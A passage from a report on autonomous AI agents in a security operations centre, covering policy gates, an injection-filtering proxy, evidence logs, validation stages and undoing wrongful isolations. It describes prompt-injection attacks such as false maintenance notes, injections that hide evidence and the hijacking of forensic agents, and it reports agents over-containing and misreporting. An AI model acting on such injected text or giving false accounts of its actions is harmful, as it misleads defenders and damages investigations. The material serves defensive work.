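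The four wrong actions would have passed every check. Koutidis and colleagues count them as contained because blocking an address is on the permitted list. But the attacker could have returned from another address using the same stolen account. A closed list limits what the agent can do but doesn't help it choose the right response.

### A filter in front of the model

The same system has a guardrail proxy, a separate layer meant to stop injected text from reaching the model. The proxy uses a language model to inspect each incoming message and to check the answer for private data. The researchers compared the proxy with directly asking the same 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4, whether a message contained an injection.

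| | Model alone | Guardrail proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, out of 200 | 50 (25.0%) | 189 (94.5%) |
| Harmless log lines blocked, out of 1,000 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Median time per message | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

The proxy is slow because a harmless message needs three model calls in sequence, to inspect the message, answer it and inspect the answer. Fourteen seconds matters little if an analyst takes half an hour to approve an isolation, but it matters more if the agent acts alone, since the fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded reached a second system in 27 seconds. The researchers tried a smaller model as a first filter, which cut the median time to 0.18 seconds but reduced detection to 58%.

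The detection rate is weak evidence about cover stories, the attacks that worked best in Canale's experiments, because none of the 200 test messages was designed as one. Of those messages, 150 were realistic log entries containing jailbreak prompts (attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful content) taken from public collections. The other 50 were disguised versions of such prompts, for example with encoded text or invisible characters.

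A cover story, such as a false maintenance note, would probably pass this filter because it only describes an event. The proxy is instructed to let through logs that describe events and block logs that contain orders to the model. The 1,000 harmless lines were ordinary system logs, so the test does not show whether a stricter filter could separate false notes from honest ones.

Blocking a message can also hide an attack. When the proxy detects an injection, it returns a standard refusal and the main model never reads the log. An attacker could add a crude injection to evidence of a break-in to keep the model from reading it. The SOC's software should therefore send every blocked message to an analyst and never record the refusal as a verdict that the activity was harmless.

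### PocketAgents and SENTINEL-RL

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built a gate that accepts only a complete report in a fixed format, with an action from the agent's approved list. They checked only after the run whether each target appeared in the evidence the agent had read, so an invented address in a well-formed report could still have led to a block.

The gate was tested in 18 trials of one simulated attack, using three models. In 13, the agent blocked the attacker's server and no files left the network. In another, the agent submitted a valid report that did not confirm an attack. In the other four, the gate rejected the agent's answer because it contained no complete report, and the attack infected seven machines and stole four files. In one of these four, the model had produced eight reports during its investigation but did not include one in its final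 answer. A strict gate can let an attack succeed because of a formatting error, so a rejected answer should at least trigger an alert to an analyst.

GPT-5.2 stopped the attack in all six of its trials, and GPT-4o mini in two of six. Every trial contained an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would block something harmless.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) limits the investigation as well as the response. A program trained by trial and error chooses the next search, and code prevents it from reaching a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. A language model then checks whether the evidence supports the proposal. The design also includes software that tests a containment action in a simulated copy of the network before the action runs on the real one.

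The two-source rule would stop some hasty verdicts, but two sources can support the same wrong conclusion. The hospital's patient-record move would have looked like theft in both the EDR software and the server's own logs.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested detection and speed but not these safeguards. On eight days of recorded network activity not used in training, 91% of the program's alarms were correct and it found 87% of the attacks. The paper is also inconsistent about approval. One passage requires a person to approve every change to the infrastructure, while another lets the agent take reversible actions, such as quarantining a mailbox, once the language model has checked them. A buyer who found this contradiction in a product's documentation would need to test which rule the software enforces.

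### How a strict rule can protect an intruder

A gate that never isolates tier-0 assets also protects an intruder who has reached one, and intruders often do. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78% of attacks directed by people. In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller was the main machine spreading the ransomware. Microsoft sells protection against these attacks and does not describe the sample behind the figures.

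Agent-Lock adds to the problem because it pages a person when it escalates a request but not when it blocks one. It only returns an error to the agent and records the decision. If the agent correctly identified an intruder on a domain controller, the gate would stop it from isolating the machine, and the SOC's analysts might not know about the intruder. The hospital should have the gate page an analyst whenever it blocks an action on a tier-0 asset.

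The default for unknown machines can help an intruder in the same way. If an intruder connects their own laptop to the hospital's network, the laptop will be missing from the inventory, so Agent-Lock would treat it as tier 0 and refuse to isolate it.

A machine can be partly contained instead of being fully isolated or left alone. *Automatic attack disruption*, a Microsoft blog post (AvivSharon, 2025), describes this approach for domain controllers and other critical servers. Defender restricts the network functions an attacker is using and leaves essential ones running. Microsoft says it also limits automatic full isolation to workstations that run its security software, and claims that it acts only at a threshold of 99% precision.

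In Microsoft's example, a group using the Akira ransomware attacked a manufacturer, took over a domain controller and created new administrator accounts. Defender contained two accounts and the attackers' own device, but this did not stop the attack. The attackers signed in again with a spare account and tried to encrypt other machines from the domain controller. Defender then partially contained the domain controller and the spare account, which stopped the encryption on the machines Defender protected.

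Partial containment lowers the threshold for acting because a mistake costs less. With the earlier invented figures, the threshold for isolating a domain controller was 91%. If partial containment cut the cost of a mistake from $500,000 to $50,000 and prevented as much damage, the threshold would fall to 50%. The hospital's gate could then block full isolation of a sign-in server but allow or escalate partial containment.

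### Out-of-date records and the wrong laptop

Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which every safeguard but one works. During an approved migration, an agent sees mass renaming of files on an important server, mistakes it for ransomware and isolates the server. Staff can intervene promptly, reverse the isolation and reconstruct what happened from the logs, but a customer-facing service has already gone down. The safeguard that failed was the agent's limits, which did not account for the migration.

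Kang and colleagues recommend that the agent advise rather than act when information about planned changes is missing or out of date. For the hospital, the gate could check when it last received the change calendar and escalate every isolation if the copy is more than, say, 15 minutes old. However, an intruder who took the calendar offline could then force every isolation to wait for approval. The check also depends on staff recording their plans in the calendar, which they did not do for the hospital's Sunday-morning move.

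Even with perfect records, a gate can approve the wrong action. Suppose an infected payroll laptop sends a file to a healthy one, and both appear in the same incident. The agent tries to isolate the healthy laptop, which is in tier 3, has no change ticket and belongs to the incident. The agent is also still within its isolation budget. Every check passes, so the healthy laptop is disconnected while the infected one stays on the network.

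## Keeping evidence intact when an agent investigates and acts

After the agent disconnects the healthy payroll laptop, the hospital has to find out what the intruder did on the infected one and why the agent chose the wrong machine. The agent's actions can destroy the evidence needed to answer both questions.

### What the standards require

Evidence has integrity if it is still what it was when someone collected it. The chain of custody supports that claim by recording who held the evidence, when, and that nobody altered it. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, list what the chain must document. Their guidelines, also called RFC 3227, come from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. The list covers:

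- who found and collected the evidence, where and when
- who handled or examined it, where and when
- who had custody in each period, and how they stored it
- when and how it passed from one person to another

The guidelines also say that evidence for a court must be admissible, authentic, complete, reliable and believable. Completeness is a particular problem for agents. The evidence must tell the whole story and not just one side, so an agent that saves only the events behind its verdict would fail this requirement.

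Two later documents address similar topics. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) is a standard for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. NIST's SP 800-86 (2006) explains how to fit forensic work into incident response. Both predate SOC agents. NIST sometimes revises or withdraws older guides, so an organisation should check the status of SP 800-86 before citing it in a policy.

Brezinski and Killalea recommend automating evidence collection where possible and leaving as few decisions as possible to the person doing it. This favours collecting evidence with a playbook of fixed steps rather than an agent, though the agent can still decide that a laptop needs examining.

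### What containment destroys

Some evidence disappears within moments, while other evidence lasts for years. The order of volatility ranks evidence by how soon it disappears, so that staff can collect the shortest-lived first. Brezinski and Killalea give this example:

1. The processor's registers and cache
2. Memory, the list of running programs and the tables of network routes and addresses
3. Temporary files
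4. The disk
5. Logs about the machine that other systems hold
6. The physical set-up and the layout of the network
7. Archived copies

Memory is often the most valuable short-lived evidence, because some malware never writes its working code to disk. Several common containment and recovery actions destroy the evidence in memory.

| Action | Evidence lost | What to save first |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the machine | Memory, running programs and open connections | A copy of memory |
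| Kill a process | That program's memory and network connections | A copy of its memory and a list of its connections |
| Delete a file | The malware sample and the file's timestamps | A copy of the file |
| Isolate the machine | Open connections | A list of the connections |
| Rebuild the machine | Everything on the disk | An exact copy of the disk |

Isolation does the least damage to evidence because the machine keeps running, but Brezinski and Killalea warn that malware may wipe evidence when it detects that it has lost its network connection.

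### When to contain first

Security staff usually capture the evidence, hash it, store it and then contain the attack. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from data. If staff hash a copy of a compromised laptop's memory when they collect it, they can calculate the hash again a year later, and a different result would show that the copy has changed. They should store both the copy and its hash somewhere other than the laptop, which the intruder may still control.

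An active attack can justify containing the laptop before copying its memory. If the copy takes ten minutes and malware is encrypting 500 shared files a minute, 5,000 more files would be encrypted before the copy finished. e2e-assure, which runs security monitoring for other organisations, cites a case from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report in which an intruder went from first access to stealing data in four minutes, so a ten-minute copy would have finished after the theft began.

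The conflict is often smaller than it seems, because staff can isolate a machine and still copy its memory through the EDR software's remaining connection. Brezinski and Killalea's own steps cut off outside influence before collection begins. For the infected laptop, a playbook could work as follows:

1. Save the lists of running programs and open connections, which takes seconds.
2. Isolate the laptop.
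3. Copy its memory, then any suspicious files.
4. Hash the copies and send them to the evidence store.
5. Kill the malware, delete its files or rebuild the laptop.

If files are already being encrypted, the playbook should isolate the laptop at once. Isolation would protect the shared files, but the malware could go on encrypting the laptop's own disk. Staff might then have to kill the malware before copying its memory, unless the EDR software can suspend a program without ending it. The hospital's policy gate could refuse any request to kill a process or delete a file until the evidence store confirms it has a copy. An exception for active encryption would need its own log entry, so that investigators later know why the memory is missing.

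### Three separate records

An investigation with an agent produces three kinds of record, and the hospital should store them separately.

**The original logs** are the event records that the EDR software, firewall and servers wrote. They may contain false information from an attacker, but they preserve what each system recorded.

**The agent's account** is its interpretation of the evidence, including its summary, verdict and reasons. Injected text can distort this account even when the original logs are correct. If the SOC keeps the summary but lets the logs expire, nobody can check the summary against the logs.

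**The action log** records what the agent did. It needs at least these entries:

| Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | They include any injected text the model read. |
| Model and prompt version | A different version might have reached another verdict. |
| Tool calls and results | They separate a search that failed from one that found nothing. |
| Policy version | The gate's rules may have changed since the incident. |
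| Approver | This identifies who allowed the action, and exactly which action they approved. |
| Time | Investigators can put the agent's actions and the intruder's in order. |

Brezinski and Killalea advise recording how far each machine's clock differs from standard time. Without that record, a laptop clock running three minutes slow could make it look as if the agent isolated the laptop before the alert that prompted it.

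Shah and Kathrotia point out that the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so ordinary code around the model has to write the action log. They cite a study of stored agent runs whose logs rarely included approvals and never included times. They also recommend counting how often the agent uses each approval, because an agent that retries after a crash may carry out an approved action twice.

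A full action log would contain patients' details and any passwords that appeared in the agent's inputs. Shah and Kathrotia's design keeps only hashes and references in the log and puts the full text in a store with restricted access. The hospital must then keep the full text for as long as staff might need it, because nobody can recover the text from its hash.

### A hash chain over three records

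Hashing each log entry separately would not protect the log, because someone who changed an entry could also replace its hash. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the entry in position i, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A toy hash function can show how the chain works. It takes only the laptop number from each entry, writes it after the previous hash, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0. In the payroll case, laptop 214 is infected and laptop 385 is healthy.

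| Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads an alert about laptop 214. | 0214 ÷ 97 | 20 |
| 2. The agent asks to isolate laptop 385. | 20385 ÷ 97 | 15 |
| 3. The EDR software isolates laptop 385. | 15385 ÷ 97 | 59 |

Suppose someone changes the second record to 214 to make it look as if the agent asked for the right laptop and the EDR software made the mistake. A checker recalculates the second hash from 20214 and gets 38, which does not match the stored 15. If the forger replaces 15 with 38, the third hash fails instead, because 38385 gives 70 and the log has 59.

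The forger can replace 59 with 70 as well. All three hashes then match their records, so only a separate copy of the original final hash, 59, would expose the change. The hospital therefore has to deny the agent write access to the log and also store the latest hash where neither the agent nor anyone who can edit the log can change it. This outside copy also reveals whether records are missing from the end of the log. If someone deletes the third record, the remaining two still form a valid chain, but it ends in 15 instead of 59. Entries added since the last outside copy don't have this protection, so the hospital should copy the hash often.

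The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could easily find a false record with the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

A chain can show that a record has not changed since the software wrote it, but not whether the record was true. If the change calendar was offline and the connector logged "no planned work", the chain will preserve that error. It also cannot reveal an unlogged action. Shah and Kathrotia leave that problem open, and their design assumes that the attacker has not taken over the code that writes the log.

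Chaining adds little delay or storage. Shah and Kathrotia describe Agent Flight Recorder, which chains agents' actions and can publish its hashes on a public ledger. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

### How much a fuller log helps

In a November 2026 paper, Shah and Kathrotia tested whether more detailed logs help investigators. They constructed 240 runs of an agent working through several steps. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a forged source label, an approval reused after staff had reversed an action, or an instruction lost when the agent condensed its notes.

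| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full log, checked by code alone | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full log, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full log records what passes between the agent's inputs, notes, long-term memory and actions. When the researchers removed the links showing which inputs each output came from, the share of faults traced to the right step fell to 48.3%, the largest drop from any omission they tried. A buyer could therefore ask whether a product's log connects each isolation to the exact log entries that led to it.

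These results are probably too favourable, because the same researchers designed both the faults and the log that detects them. They have not tested the log on live agents in working systems. Even zero false alarms in 120 harmless runs would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. The comparison still gives good reason to doubt that a list of tool calls is enough. Such a list might show that the agent isolated laptop 385 without showing that an old note in its memory prompted it to.

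### Checking claims against cited events

An agent's account is easier to verify if each claim cites an event's identifier. e2e-assure says its system retrieves the cited events from the SIEM and uses fixed rules to test whether they match the claim. If they don't, the system withholds the conclusion. The company avoids using a second model to check claims because two similar models may make the same mistake.

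Suppose the hospital's agent states that laptop 385 received a malicious file at 09:02 and cites event 7741. The software can check that event 7741 exists and that its laptop, file and time match the claim. This check would catch invented events and copying errors.

But the agent can still misread a real event. Event 7741 may show that the file reached laptop 385 but not that anyone opened it, which would not be enough to conclude that the laptop is infected. e2e-assure acknowledges that evidence can narrowly support a wrong conclusion. In Canale's tests, the Gemini models cited only real events, but many of those events had nothing to do with the attack.

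The company also expects these checks to catch conclusions that depend on injected instructions. They are less likely to catch an intruder's cover story, such as a false maintenance note, because the note really is in the cited event. Citation checks also cannot find evidence the agent left out, such as a change calendar it never searched.

### When a rerun gives a different answer

Brezinski and Killalea say that investigators should be ready to repeat their methods exactly and to let independent experts test them. An agent makes exact repetition difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same input. When Nakajima asked Gemini 2.5 flash for the same brief review 50 times, his injected text succeeded in 17 runs.

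Differences between an agent's verdicts on the same case can matter in a dispute. If each rerun has a 10% chance of producing a different verdict, and the runs are independent, ten reruns have about a 65% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An employee accused of theft on an agent's verdict could probably get a contrary verdict by having the same agent rerun the case ten times.

A verdict can be wrong even when every run agrees on it. When Nakajima asked Qwen3-235B for a concise evaluation, the attack succeeded in all 50 runs.

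The hospital should therefore keep the original output and never replace it. Staff can rerun the agent on the saved inputs and tool results, but they should record every run as a separate analysis and report all the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, an analyst should decide the case from the original logs. The hospital should also save the output at the time because an exact rerun may become impossible once the supplier retires the model.

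### Attacks on forensic agents

Forensic agents collect and interpret evidence after an attack, so manipulating one can damage the investigation. Nakajima's work, from the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, sorts the results of attacks on these agents into three classes. "Hide" means getting the agent to leave out evidence, "Mislead" means directing it at something harmless, and "Exploit" means using its access to run commands, reach other machines or send data out.

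The Exploit attacks worked because forensic tools often have extensive privileges on the machines they examine. In the demonstrations, injected text led the agent to take what looked like an ordinary investigative step, and the result of that step contained further instructions. Nakajima found that the agent was more likely to recognise an attack if the injected instructions were unrelated to the investigation.

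An exploited agent also contaminates the evidence. Its commands can change files and timestamps on the machine under investigation, and those changes may appear in the machine's logs as the work of the hospital's own forensic tool. Without a log of the agent's actions, investigators could struggle to tell them apart from the intruder's.

Nakajima measured success rates only for Hide, so the results for the other two classes show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed. Restricting the agent's role prevented only the Exploit attacks.

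He recommends that a person check that the agent's answers are in the right format and contain no suspicious commands or unexpected content. A false report of "no threat" could pass all three checks, so the reviewer would also need to compare the answer with a sample of the original evidence.

### Agent output as evidence in court

US federal courts treat the authenticity of computer output separately from its reliability. A party can use a certificate under Rule 902(13) to show that a log really came from a hospital's firewall, but not that an agent interpreted the log correctly. Rule 702 requires an expert who relies on an AI tool to use reliable methods, but the rule does not clearly apply when someone without expertise presents the tool's output.

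The law professor Jeffrey Bellin considers existing rules mostly adequate but agrees that this gap exists, according to the abstract of his forthcoming article in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In his title, Bellin proposes a solution from hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules doubts that hearsay law fits, because hearsay law's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

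The committee proposed Rule 707 to close the gap by applying Rule 702's reliability tests to AI output that a party offers without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft from May 2026, which would usually require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts would be expected to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A SOC with a complete action log would be much better prepared to answer those questions.

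Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published the original draft for comment in August 2025, then decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee heard from experts in October, and by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

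It is hard to decide what the rule would cover. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The revised draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. In security tools, that definition could cover the malware rating in an EDR alert as well as the agent's verdict. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes another concern, that parties with little money could not afford the technical experts the rule would require.

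For now, a hospital that expects a US court case should have a qualified analyst examine the original logs and reach their own conclusion. The analyst can use the agent to find relevant events, but must be able to defend the conclusion without relying on the agent's analysis.

Ontario, Canada, may require more disclosure in civil cases. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposed rules, awaiting final approval in November 2026, that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind AI-generated evidence. A SOC that had not saved its agent's prompts could not comply, and one that buys its agent might need the supplier's help to describe the training.

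## Testing the agent, widening its authority and reversing its mistakes

The hospital needs validation tests before it lets the agent isolate even one laptop. A US court might one day ask for such tests too, before it accepts an agent's conclusions.

### Five stages

The six agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks, and the hospital could do this by widening the agent's authority in five stages. The limits in the last column are invented, and each organisation would have to choose its own.

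| Stage | What the agent does | What staff measure | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Works through stored past incidents | Missed attacks, wrongful proposals and wrong targets, for each alert type | Any proposal to isolate a sign-in server keeps it at this stage. |
| Shadow mode | Reads live alerts, while software records its proposed actions and executes none | Agreement with analysts, for each alert type and action, and failed searches | It misses clearly more attacks than in replay. |
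| Approval | Proposes actions that an analyst approves or rejects | Rejections, and approved actions that staff later reverse | Staff reverse more than 5% of approved actions. |
| Small group | Isolates any of 50 office laptops without approval | Wrongful isolations, time to release, and attacks found by rechecking closed alerts | Two wrongful isolations in a quarter |
| Wider use | Isolates any of the 1,200 office laptops, up to three an hour | The same, separately for each department | Two wrongful isolations in a quarter, or a change of model |

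Replay requires the search results as they stood on the day of the incident. If the agent searches today's list of malicious addresses, it may find an address that someone added because of that incident. Replay also can't show what would have happened after an isolation, because the stored logs continue as if nobody had isolated anything.

The stored incidents should include plenty of harmless ones, because an agent can recognise every attack and still contain too much. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. GPT-5.2 contained something in all 40 and made at least one wrong containment in 33. It had fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. But all four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, so they would have passed a test that scored only detection. The hospital could adopt two of the paper's measures: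 the share of actions that follow a check of the target, and the ratio of wrong containments to right ones.

At the approval stage, staff test the reviewers as well as the agent. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that an agent justify each containment by its effects on data security, availability and business continuity, cite log records, and predict what will happen if nobody acts. A reviewer can check each claim. The hospital could also plant a few proposals it knows are wrong, with the EDR software set to ignore them. The share that reviewers approve is an estimate of w, the decision rule's term for wrongful actions that a reviewer lets through.

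The 50 laptops in the fourth stage should resemble the other 1,150. Results from the IT department's laptops might not apply to payroll, because IT staff run administrative tools all day. Bugal, the Sophos security chief, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's past decisions.

### Measuring agreement with analysts

An overall agreement figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the hospital's agent handles 1,000 alerts in shadow mode. It agrees with analysts on 882 of 900 reported emails (98%) but on only 60 of 100 malware alerts from laptops. Its overall agreement is 94%, but it is wrong on up to 40% of the laptop alerts, and laptops are the only machines it will be allowed to isolate.

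Agreement on the verdict can also hide disagreement about the response. If the agent and the analysts both judge 20 laptop alerts malicious, they agree on every verdict. But if the agent proposes isolation every time, while the analysts isolated 12 laptops and only blocked an address in the other 8 cases, they agree on 60% of the actions.

Analysts' past verdicts are an imperfect standard. *SIR-Bench* cites a range of 85% to 90% for the share of real attacks that experienced analysts recognise. If the hospital's analysts recognise 85%, a perfect agent would disagree with them about the other 15%, and staff would count those correct verdicts as errors, while giving a score of 100% to an agent that repeated all the analysts' mistakes.

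Past actions are no better as a standard. An analyst may have left an infected laptop connected because nobody on the night shift had permission to isolate it. The hospital therefore needs some cases where it knows independently what happened, such as attacks its own testers carried out. Two analysts who have not seen the agent's verdicts could reinvestigate a random sample of the other cases, including those where the agent and the original analyst agreed.

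### Elastic's feedback loop

Elastic, which sells security software, says its own SOC raised agreement between its agents and analysts from 60% to 92% without changing models. At 60%, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries because checking a wrong one took longer than investigating the alert themselves.

Elastic then gave the agents more context: the investigation guide for the rule that raised the alert, personnel data such as whether the user is about to leave, and 30 days of closed cases from the same rule. Three agents now work in sequence:

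1. The first looks for patterns in the past cases, including cases where the AI's verdict differed from the analyst's.
2. The second follows the guide, runs its own searches and reaches a verdict.
3. The third writes the summary that analysts read.

The first agent's instructions describe the analyst's chosen reason for closing a case as something that "should be seen as the truth". Analysts can also explain why a verdict was wrong, and the agent can read that explanation the next time the rule raises an alert. This is a sensible way to correct repeated mistakes, but if an analyst closes a real attack as harmless, the agent treats that error as fact when a similar attack arrives.

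Elastic has since added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button, which fills in the closure notes and closes the case with one click. An analyst in a hurry can use it to confirm a wrong verdict. This raises the measured agreement, and the closure can then serve as evidence for the next verdict. The two published percentages may also not be fully comparable. Analysts were ignoring the summaries when agreement was 60% but had begun to start from them by the time it was 92%, so some of the increase could come from analysts following the agents.

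The 92% figure also does not measure how well the agents recognise attacks. In Elastic's example, 48 of a rule's 50 alerts were false, so an agent that called every alert false would score 96%.

An intruder with a stolen account could exploit the history by repeating harmless activity that triggers a rule, letting analysts close the alerts for a few weeks, and then attacking in a way that triggers the same rule. The first agent can also draw a false conclusion from injected text in a case comment and pass that conclusion to the second agent, which has tools. Elastic says that injected content cannot override the first agent's behaviour because that agent has no tools, but the lack of tools only stops it from running an attacker's command.

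The hospital could keep the feedback and reduce these risks by leaving one-click closures and AI-written comments out of the history, and by measuring agreement only where analysts recorded a verdict before they saw the agent's. It could let a rule's history lower an alert's priority, but never close the alert without evidence from the current event. Addington's Agent-Lock has a similar limit. It adjusts the trust given to each source of evidence according to how past incidents turned out, but the gate blocks disruptive actions on tier-0 assets however high that trust rises.

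### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent isolates n machines and none of the isolations is wrongful. If its true rate of wrongful isolation is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

At a higher rate, at least one wrongful isolation would have occurred more than 95% of the time. The last column below assumes 16 automatic actions a day, as in Canale's simulated company.

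| Cases without a wrongful action | Highest rate still plausible | Wrongful actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | One every 8 hours |
| 50 | 5.8% | About one a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 2 months |

The first row applies to Agent-Lock's zero violations in 15 cases with injected text or false logs. Addington ran each case five times, but repeat runs largely test the same thing, so the 75 runs don't count as 75 independent cases and don't support a limit of 4%.

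*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes software that detects and repairs agents' mistakes. The software raised no false alarms on 50 safe tasks in a simulated physical environment or on 35 safe tasks in a web browser, which gives upper limits on the false-alarm rate of about 6% and 8%. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The unfinished tasks may have given the software less to judge, so the upper limit for browser tasks could be higher than 8%.

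The hospital faces the same problem of independence. If 300 correct isolations all come from one malware outbreak, they amount to roughly one good decision repeated 300 times. A clean record on laptops does not carry over to servers. If one of 300 isolations is wrongful, the upper limit on the wrongful isolation rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The number of clean cases needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. With the earlier invented figures, isolating domain controllers without approval was worthwhile only if fewer than about 9% of isolations were wrongful. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 32 clean cases. A hospital with four domain controllers is unlikely to collect that many, so the agent would stay at the approval stage for them indefinitely.

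The same formula applies to missed attacks. If the agent catches all 20 attacks in a test, it could still miss up to 14% of similar attacks.

### What a security test must include

Ordinary alerts, however many, do not show how the agent behaves when someone is trying to deceive it or when its information is wrong. A security test needs at least five parts:

- **Attackers who adapt.** The tester plants a cover story, sees the verdict and rewrites the text, as Canale's adaptive attacker did. The result should state how many tries each success took, and whether the policy gate stopped the action.
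- **Attack types absent from tuning.** If staff adjusted the agent's instructions using certain attacks, good results on those attacks may only reflect the adjustment. They should hold some types back until the final test, as Canale did.
- **Failed data sources.** Staff disconnect the change calendar, make a search return an empty list, and delay the EDR logs. The agent should report that evidence is missing and pass the case to a person.
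- **Stale inventories.** Staff label a test server as an office laptop and reassign an address after the inventory's last update, then check whether the gate still approves an isolation.
- **A repeat after every change.** The hospital runs the whole test again when the supplier replaces the model.

Bugal recommends checking that systems still produce useful logs under unusual loads and during malicious activity, since an agent cannot investigate unrecorded events. He also suggests that a critical system send its logs almost immediately instead of every 15 minutes. The hospital could include a 15-minute delay in its test, because an agent that searches before the logs arrive would find nothing.

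An agent also needs retesting when its instructions or context change. Elastic's agreement rate rose by 32 percentage points without a change of model, and a careless edit could presumably lower it as much. Addington recommends replaying stored cases before any change to the gate's rules, and giving emergency rules an expiry date. Vallabhaneni and colleagues would run a new model in shadow mode beside the current one, and reject any update whose detection rate on a fixed set of past attacks falls below a threshold. They describe this procedure but report no results. The test set also needs new attacks from time to time, or staff will gradually tune the agent to pass it.

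### Recovering from a wrongful isolation

Suppose the agent isolates laptop 385, the healthy machine in the payroll case, while the malware is on laptop 214. The hospital's staff could recover in six steps:

1. **Confirm the mistake.** The employee calls the help desk, or the analyst on duty finds the error in the 15-minute check. The analyst compares the laptop's permanent identifier with the original alert.
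2. **Stop further actions.** The analyst turns off automatic isolation at the policy gate and leaves the agent's searches running.
3. **Check that the laptop is clean.** Staff scan it and examine its running programs and connections through the EDR link, which isolation leaves open. The employee can use a spare laptop in the meantime.
4. **Restore the connection without the agent.** A person releases laptop 385 from the EDR console and isolates laptop 214.
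5. **Record the cause.** Staff save the agent's trace and the gate's decision, then identify which step went wrong.
6. **Lower the agent's authority.** Isolations after this type of alert need approval again until staff have fixed the cause and retested the agent.

The emergency stop in the second step must work at the gate. If staff disable only the account, a program that already has one of Defender's one-hour access tokens may be able to go on isolating machines. Requests already sent are also a danger because, according to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, Defender keeps trying for up to three days to isolate a machine that was offline when the request arrived. Staff therefore have to look for pending isolations as well as completed ones, or a healthy laptop could lose its connection when it comes back online after a long weekend.

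Vallabhaneni and colleagues include a stop that returns their whole system to basic rule-based logging in under a minute. The hospital should time its own stop in a drill. Staff would have to stop attack disruption separately.

### Release and exclusions in Defender

Staff can normally release an isolated machine in Defender with one button on its page. According to Microsoft, they can also select several actions of the same type in the Action center and undo them together. This would help after a burst of wrongful isolations, but anyone who undoes every isolation will also reconnect the infected machines.

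If an isolated machine stops responding, an administrator can download a script that forces its release. The script works only on certain versions of Windows, is valid for one machine and expires after three days. Someone may have to carry it to the machine if the network connection is down.

The person on duty may not have permission to release anything. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* explains that a greyed-out release option can mean the analyst's role lacks permission to use it, and that a machine missing from the list may belong to a device group the analyst cannot see. Releasing a contained user requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft advises organisations to reserve for emergencies. When attack disruption contains a user, Defender lifts the containment within five days, which is too long for a doctor to wait. The hospital should rehearse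 a release at night, using the night shift's own accounts.

Exclusions can limit the damage while a machine is isolated, but only if staff set them up in advance. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* distinguishes full isolation, which allows only Defender's own traffic, from selective isolation, which also allows traffic for listed programs and addresses. For example, the hospital might let a ward computer stay connected to the prescription server. A new exclusion does not apply to a machine that is already isolated, so staff would have to release the machine and isolate it again. Microsoft also warns that every exclusion weakens isolation, since malware may be able to use the same opening.

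Machines that reach the internet through a web proxy and servers that run Microsoft's Hyper-V software need attention before the agent gets any authority over them. The machines that use a proxy may be unable to recover from full isolation, and Microsoft recommends selective isolation for them. Isolating a Hyper-V server also cuts off every virtual machine on it.

A time limit would help when nobody notices a mistake. When Microsoft's attack disruption isolates a workstation, the isolation ends automatically, and staff can end it sooner. The hospital's gate could also end an isolation after an hour unless an analyst extends it. But if the analysts are too busy to look, an infected laptop would return to the network, so the gate should alert someone before the time runs out.

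### Actions that staff cannot fully undo

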